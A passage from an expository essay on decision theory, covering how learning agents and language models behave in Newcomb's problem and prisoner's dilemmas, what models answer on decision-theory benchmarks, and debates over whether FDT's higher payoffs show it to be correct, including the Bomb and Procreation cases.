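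Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on randomly chosen days, its data will show fewer accidents on those days. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, and every journey will take longer.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take one box, but not which act it will pick on a given occasion. The clear box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. The average rewards are:

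One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 each time. But whatever *p* is, the learner finds that taking both boxes has earned 5 more than taking one, so it takes both more often. This lowers *p*, and if the learner settles on a policy, it takes both boxes every time and earns only 5.

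Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner ends up choosing only the acts with the highest estimated value, and those estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if each act the learner takes is the best available, given that it has that policy. The condition is close to Jeffrey's ratification test, which also rules out taking one box. A learner that stops experimenting too soon could keep taking one box, because it might never find out that taking both pays more.

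Some learners never settle on a policy. In the version of Death in Damascus that Bell and colleagues use, Death knows only the traveller's probabilities, so choosing each city with equal probability is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that almost always picks the act with the highest estimated value can't adopt this policy, because it never chooses evenly. A learner whose choice probabilities change more smoothly with its estimates can adopt it, and in simulations of a slightly different version, such a learner reliably found the right probabilities if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

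They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the learner, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. Their simulated learners kept switching from one favourite move to another. They suspect that these learners can never settle in this game, but haven't proved it.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that ordinary learners in a version of Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The difference may come from what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts the learner's act with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. When the learner tries taking one box, that box is usually full, so it learns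 to take one. If the predictor knows only the probability of each act, the box's contents can't depend on which act the learner happens to try. Bell and colleagues think this is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing each random draw.

Even a learner that takes one box isn't necessarily following FDT, because it has only learned that one-boxing earns more. Bell and colleagues also cite work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of acts. These learners usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility, which in the Newcomb problem above means always taking one box. What a program learns therefore depends on whether its designers have it evaluate acts or policies.

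It can also depend on who gives the rewards. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who bases the score on expected utility. Both use a decision theory, the agent to choose and the overseer to calculate the score. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who follows EDT and doesn't look in the box before scoring will give one-boxing the higher score, so even an agent that follows CDT will take one box.

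### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Language models learn from human writing as well as from rewards, so they may absorb writers' views on decision theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models play a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt scores the other player's similarity to them from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each decision.

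With no mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but went back to defecting at higher scores, which none of the decision theories would recommend.

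Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons the players wrote before choosing. The players nearly always considered their own payoff and seldom considered the total for both. As the score rose, more of them reasoned that similar players would choose alike. So the cooperation seems to come largely from reasoning about their own payoffs, not from kindness. Some models, such as GPT 5.4 mini, instead reasoned that they couldn't affect the other player's choice, which is the reasoning behind CDT.

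Whether an agent should cooperate depends on both the score and what the other player does when he doesn't match the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *b* be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent. If he does the opposite the rest of the time, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting 3 − 2*b*, so the agent should cooperate when *b* is above 0.75. If he defects the rest of the time, cooperating is still worth 2*b* but defecting is worth 1, so *b* only has to be above 0.5. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually assumed the other player would defect the rest of the time, though a few assumed he would do the opposite.

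These calculations are enough for EDT, but under FDT it also matters why the choices match, and some of the models did not take this into account. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Behaviour was closer to what FDT recommends in a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, cited by Kundu and colleagues, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to share its reasoning, not on whether the two were the same model.

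### What models say about decision theory

DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research, tests a model's understanding of decision theory separately from its preferences. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. Another 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed answer. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

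Developers have begun to test for this themselves. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

An attitude "favourable to EDT" may be just as favourable to FDT. Emery Cooper went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all gave the same answer. On two, ordinary EDT differed from the other two theories, and one was unclear. FDT differed from both forms of EDT on only one question, because that question mentioned EDT by name. High agreement with EDT on such questions therefore mainly shows that a model rejects CDT.

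Cooper excluded a further 16 questions on which a model might give the "CDT" answer for reasons other than agreeing with CDT. One of these, quoted in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, is whether an AI assistant must warn its user after noticing that a program she wrote will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as agreeing with CDT, though one can reject CDT and still think that no warning is necessary.

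Choosing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem does not by itself distinguish FDT from EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, put this problem and Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. (A "thirder" gives heads a probability of one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem.) All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six chose to smoke, and Qwen3-Max declined to answer the smoking question. One-boxing and smoking are the choices FDT recommends, but a follower of EDT who uses the tickle defence only in the smoking case would make the same choices. The models may also have learned the answers from online discussions of these two famous puzzles.

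Changing the amounts gives some idea of whether they were applying a theory. When the possible $1,000,000 became $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes and the others did not. The post suggests that the models that kept to one box were more principled. But with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected values under both EDT and FDT are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

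Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

DeepSeek was therefore right to switch under either theory. Grok 4 calculated about the same figures and still took one box, which looks more like repeating a familiar answer than applying a decision rule. One box would be better only if the predictor were right more than about 99.95% of the time.

The test was small, and prompting the models for their "personal" answers may have influenced the results. The post also reports earlier results. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher scores on their decision theory questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box. In another informal test, in June 2025, every model took one box. The link with ability has therefore appeared in more than one generation of models, but its cause is unclear. Better models may find the arguments for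 one-boxing more convincing, or they may have learned more from what its supporters have written.

A model's answer to a described puzzle is weaker evidence of how it would act as an agent, because it would then have to notice for itself that another system was predicting or copying it, without anyone labelling the situation as Newcomb's problem. The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that this matters. Modern models that cooperated when told that the other player was similar to them defected when similarity was left out of the prompt, even though the other player could well have been a copy of the same model.

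## Whether gaining more utility shows a theory to be right

FDT took over Topper's simulated populations because agents who followed it scored more points. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat a higher score as evidence that a theory is correct, which they call their primary case for FDT. If 100 followers of FDT face a Newcomb predictor who is right 99% of the time, they can expect about $99 million in total, while 100 followers of CDT can expect about $1.1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They say it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality in case their children read them and did worse.

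Followers of EDT do equally well in Newcomb's problem. They were already taunting two-boxers with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" in the 1970s, when CDT's defenders worked out their answer.

### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Joyce illustrates this with a version of the problem in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Whatever he paid in is already there, so refusing just leaves you $1,000 poorer than accepting would.

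Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor paid them and punished everyone else. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whether she reasons her way to that choice or makes it on a whim.

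Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as saying only that the predictor rewards one-boxing, which happens to be irrational. On this reading their answer is accurate, but it works only for someone who already thinks one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares say it therefore begs the question against a new theory. We have other reasons to reject alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad advice nearly everywhere else, and they think the smoking lesion gives us another reason to reject EDT.

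Lewis conceded that his answer need not persuade a one-boxer. He imagined the predictor announcing that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT rejects. If EDT rejects either choice, making that choice is a sign of the million, so EDT recommends it. If EDT rejects neither, there is never a million, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better and EDT rejects one-boxing after all. The story is therefore impossible, and a follower of EDT can consistently deny that anyone could foreseeably reward what she considers irrational. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, also holds that the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

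### Comparing agents who had the same chances

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends CDT by arguing that one-boxers and two-boxers have unequal opportunities. In his "Bluecomb" case, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he sees that the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he throws away $1,000 every month by leaving the second box. Wells says the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans people's brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers are then richer because that property gives them a chance at the million.

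A follower of FDT can agree about Bluecomb, since eye colour doesn't depend on a person's decision function. She can also accept that comparisons are fair only between agents who had the same opportunities. But she will say that two-boxers had the opportunity to be one-boxers. If the scan detects how a person makes decisions, its result depends on the output of that person's decision function.

Wells then offers a case in which everyone has equal opportunities and followers of EDT still do worse. A box contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin. The agent may take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases he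 tosses a coin to decide. She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking. If the predictor is perfect, the expected values under EDT once she has looked are:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

She will therefore pay $3,000 whatever the light shows. Before looking, she can see that this would lose her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. So does a follower of FDT, because no output of her decision function can affect the coin. The case is an argument from utility against ordinary EDT, but it gives no reason to prefer CDT to FDT.

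EDT's followers also have to limit the argument when the boxes are transparent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Their friend Fred once saw that his box was full, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica, who found her own box empty, thinks Fred was wrong even though he ended up richer than she did. She says the comparison is unfair because Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. A follower of FDT would say that Fred chose correctly. If riches are the test, it is hard to see why we should compare only people with the same evidence.

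To test both players on the same opportunities, Chloe suggests asking how much each would have made by choosing differently with the same series of boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Erica averages $900,000 by taking one box but would have averaged $901,000 by taking both. Chloe averages $101,000 by taking both and would have averaged $100,000 by taking one.

Neither choice passes this test when $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the player not to choose. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, a player who always picks the black door averages $20 but would have averaged $80 from the white one, and the reverse is true for a player who always picks white. Chloe eventually decides that rationality shows in how much wealth an agent creates, not in how much the agent ends up with. Each side can therefore connect rationality with money, but only by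 choosing what to hold fixed when it compares people.

### Fair problems

No theory does best in every possible problem. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The difference in meals is not evidence for either theory. Greene compares such cases to testing a flu treatment when someone is poisoning every patient who takes it.

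Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, because the payment rewards a theory. It is also unfair if the mind reader pays people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payment rewards what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem itself as fair, and say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

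Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose an organizer has a copy of an FDT agent and asks it to press a red or a green button. He then pays $1,000 to any player who presses the button the copy didn't press. An FDT agent always presses the same button as her copy, so she gets nothing. A CDT agent who can work out which button the copy pressed will press the other one and win. The game seems to fit the definition of fairness, because the organizer pays players only for which button they press, but it is clearly rigged against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. Both would get nothing. They don't know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem, or whether one always exists.

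Greene similarly excludes problems in which the rewards "essentially reference" the theory that the agent follows. The button game tests this definition too, because its rule mentions a copy of one particular agent but not the player's theory. Excluding every problem that involves copies would also exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma, one of FDT's best cases.

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition of a fair problem leaves "depends on" open. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would have happened had she behaved differently, a follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because her payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. FDT does well across fair problems if one interprets dependence as FDT does, but that interpretation is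 in dispute. The argument still has some value, but FDT's successes can't persuade someone who rejects its idea of dependence.

### Bomb

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT does very badly by the standard of utility. In his Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

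Under CDT and EDT, she should pay $100 to take Right. Under FDT, she considers what would follow from each output she might give on seeing the bomb. Let *D* be the dollar loss she would consider as bad as burning to death.

Output "Left": 10⁻²⁴ × D

Output "Right": about $100

If her decision function returns "Left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and not placed the bomb, so she can take Left safely and for free. Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If a trillion trillion people had this policy, about one of them would burn and the others would save $100 each. But MacAskill's agent can already see the bomb, so she will certainly die if she takes Left.

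This violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what each option would give her should take the best one. Some people object that a good reasoner is never completely certain what an option would give her. MacAskill replies that one could write a very similar principle for agents who are nearly certain.

A MIRI employee replied that the principle stops an agent from making good bets. Suppose a predictor offers her $2 if she calls a coin toss correctly and asks her for $1 if she doesn't, but pays only if he expects that she would have paid after losing. Being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent who follows the principle would keep her dollar after losing, so the predictor will never pay her when she wins. MacAskill could accept this result, as he could in counterfactual mugging, but anyone who rejects FDT's advice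 in Bomb because of this principle must also turn down some attractive bets.

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that he doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left, so the real agent finds a bomb only when the predictor has made a mistake. The real agent's choice on seeing the bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so an updateless agent takes Right like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. In that case, an agent who would take Left sees the bomb every time in the simulation but only once in a trillion trillion cases in reality, so she can be almost certain that she is the simulation. Taking Left then saves her real counterpart $100. The commenter thought this argument could satisfy an AI, which needn't have selfish values. A human who cares about herself and not about her copies may still have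 good reason to take Right.

Abram Demski defended taking Left even if the agent knows she is real. He argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it, which he called the problem's "construction". He would then judge agents by how well they can expect to do under that construction, using the probabilities they start with. The description of Bomb implies that the agent could have found Left empty, so Demski includes that possibility when judging her choice.

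MacAskill thought this standard would give absurd advice in ordinary life. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By his original probabilities, he should apparently still choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by those probabilities is to taste both and then eat whichever he likes more. This answer works for sandwiches, since nobody predicts MacAskill's choice and the best policy coincides with the best choice now. In Bomb, the best policy and the best choice now differ, and Demski's standard gives no reason why someone facing a bomb should care how well she could have expected to do before she saw it.

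Recent writing has mostly repeated these positions. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, from August 2025, defends FDT's verdict in Bomb by arguing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Bentham's Bulldog replied to FDT's defenders in June 2026 that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and that the recommendations it seems to give are extremely implausible. Both complaints can be true of different problems, but Bomb is not a good example of underspecification. The predictor simulates the agent, which is about as clear a case as there is of two systems computing the same function.

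*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) tries to make the advice in Bomb less shocking by treating it as advice to honour a commitment. The agent still takes Left, but to cooperate with her past self, not because it is the rational act.

### Procreation

The predictor in Bomb is almost never wrong, so only an extraordinarily unlucky follower of FDT would see the bomb. In Schwarz's "Procreation" case, though, followers of FDT normally do badly. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed.

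Suppose he values never existing at 0, a miserable life as a father at 60 and a childless life at 100. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same decision function as his own.

Output "procreate": 60

Output "don't": (1 − r) × 100

If *r* is above 0.4, he should procreate under FDT, because the risk of never existing outweighs the benefit of a childless life. A follower of CDT in the same position knows that he already exists, so he has no children and gets 100.

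A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to choose alike. If each man had children only because his father did, nothing would explain how the family began. The reader added that if the link between generations is only probable, FDT still makes its followers more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the version with a probable link and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

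Whether followers of CDT or FDT do better depends on which people are compared. Among people who exist, the follower of CDT has the better life, but partly because his father followed FDT. If sons always followed the same theory as their fathers, selfish followers of CDT would have no children, and soon none would be left to compare. A defender of FDT might instead call the problem unfair, because the son's payoff depends on someone else's choice. But the same is true of the twin prisoner's dilemma, so she would have to explain why only one of the two problems is a fair test.

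### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Schwarz accepts that being disposed to choose as FDT recommends can be useful. An engineer designing an agent should consider how its dispositions will affect the situations it gets into, for example by discouraging blackmailers. But he thinks the question of which dispositions to build in is different from the question of which act is rational once the agent is in a situation. The best design also depends on the agent's environment, since it would be unwise to build a follower of FDT if someone set out to punish them.

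Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences adds them up:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
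| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so she does it under CDT. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. Choosing an agent's values, when that is possible, is a reasonable way to get it to cooperate, but it leaves open what a selfish agent should do.

MacAskill draws a similar distinction and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between different measures of success. Sometimes they ask how agents do over their lives, sometimes how they do on average if they face one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how they would do in possibilities that didn't happen. He also thinks the example of the daughter proves little. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. He would also hope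 that she followed a theory other than FDT if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

He proposes using CDT to assess acts and kinds of people separately. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. This lets him agree with much of FDT's advice about character without accepting its verdicts about acts. The proposal has a practical weakness, because someone who has become the right kind of person will regularly act wrongly by its standards, and she can't follow its verdicts about acts without ceasing to be that kind of person.

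Greene explains the disagreement by treating decision problems as experiments. An experimenter who wants to know what an *act* achieves holds the prediction fixed, varies the act, and finds that taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000. An experimenter who wants to know what a *decision theory* achieves gives people different theories before the predictor examines them, and finds that theories that recommend one box make people richer. Both results are correct, and both use only ordinary causation. Greene thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality, since it would be odd for rationality to hold back an agent with accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. Schwarz and MacAskill think the first is the right test of a rational act. The argument from utility depends on the premise that we should judge an act by the success of the procedure that recommends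 it. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that one-boxers win more and still take both boxes.

However, Greene's experiment doesn't support everything in FDT. It begins when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. MacAskill's predictor is long dead, so Bomb may well be such a case. To defend taking Left there, a follower of FDT has to evaluate the output of a function wherever anyone computes it, which goes beyond evaluating the theories people adopt.

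The dispute was still open in 2026. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports no consensus on the problems that divide CDT and EDT, and proposes to restate both theories in the structural equations that statisticians use to study causes. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once someone specifies how the predictor works. With present technology, a predictor could forecast choices from statistical patterns well enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should clearly take both. He argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind the simulation would be conscious. The person choosing then can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she gives each possibility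 a probability of one half and cares about the real participant's money, taking one box costs her $500 on average and gains her $500,000, so CDT recommends it too.

If Neal is right, one-boxers have their largest advantage in the cases where followers of CDT would also take one box. But his standard problem is about human participants. Someone with a program's source code might be able to prove what it will do without running anything that could have experiences. A program that follows CDT would then have no reason to think it was in a simulation, so it would take both boxes and usually find the opaque one empty.
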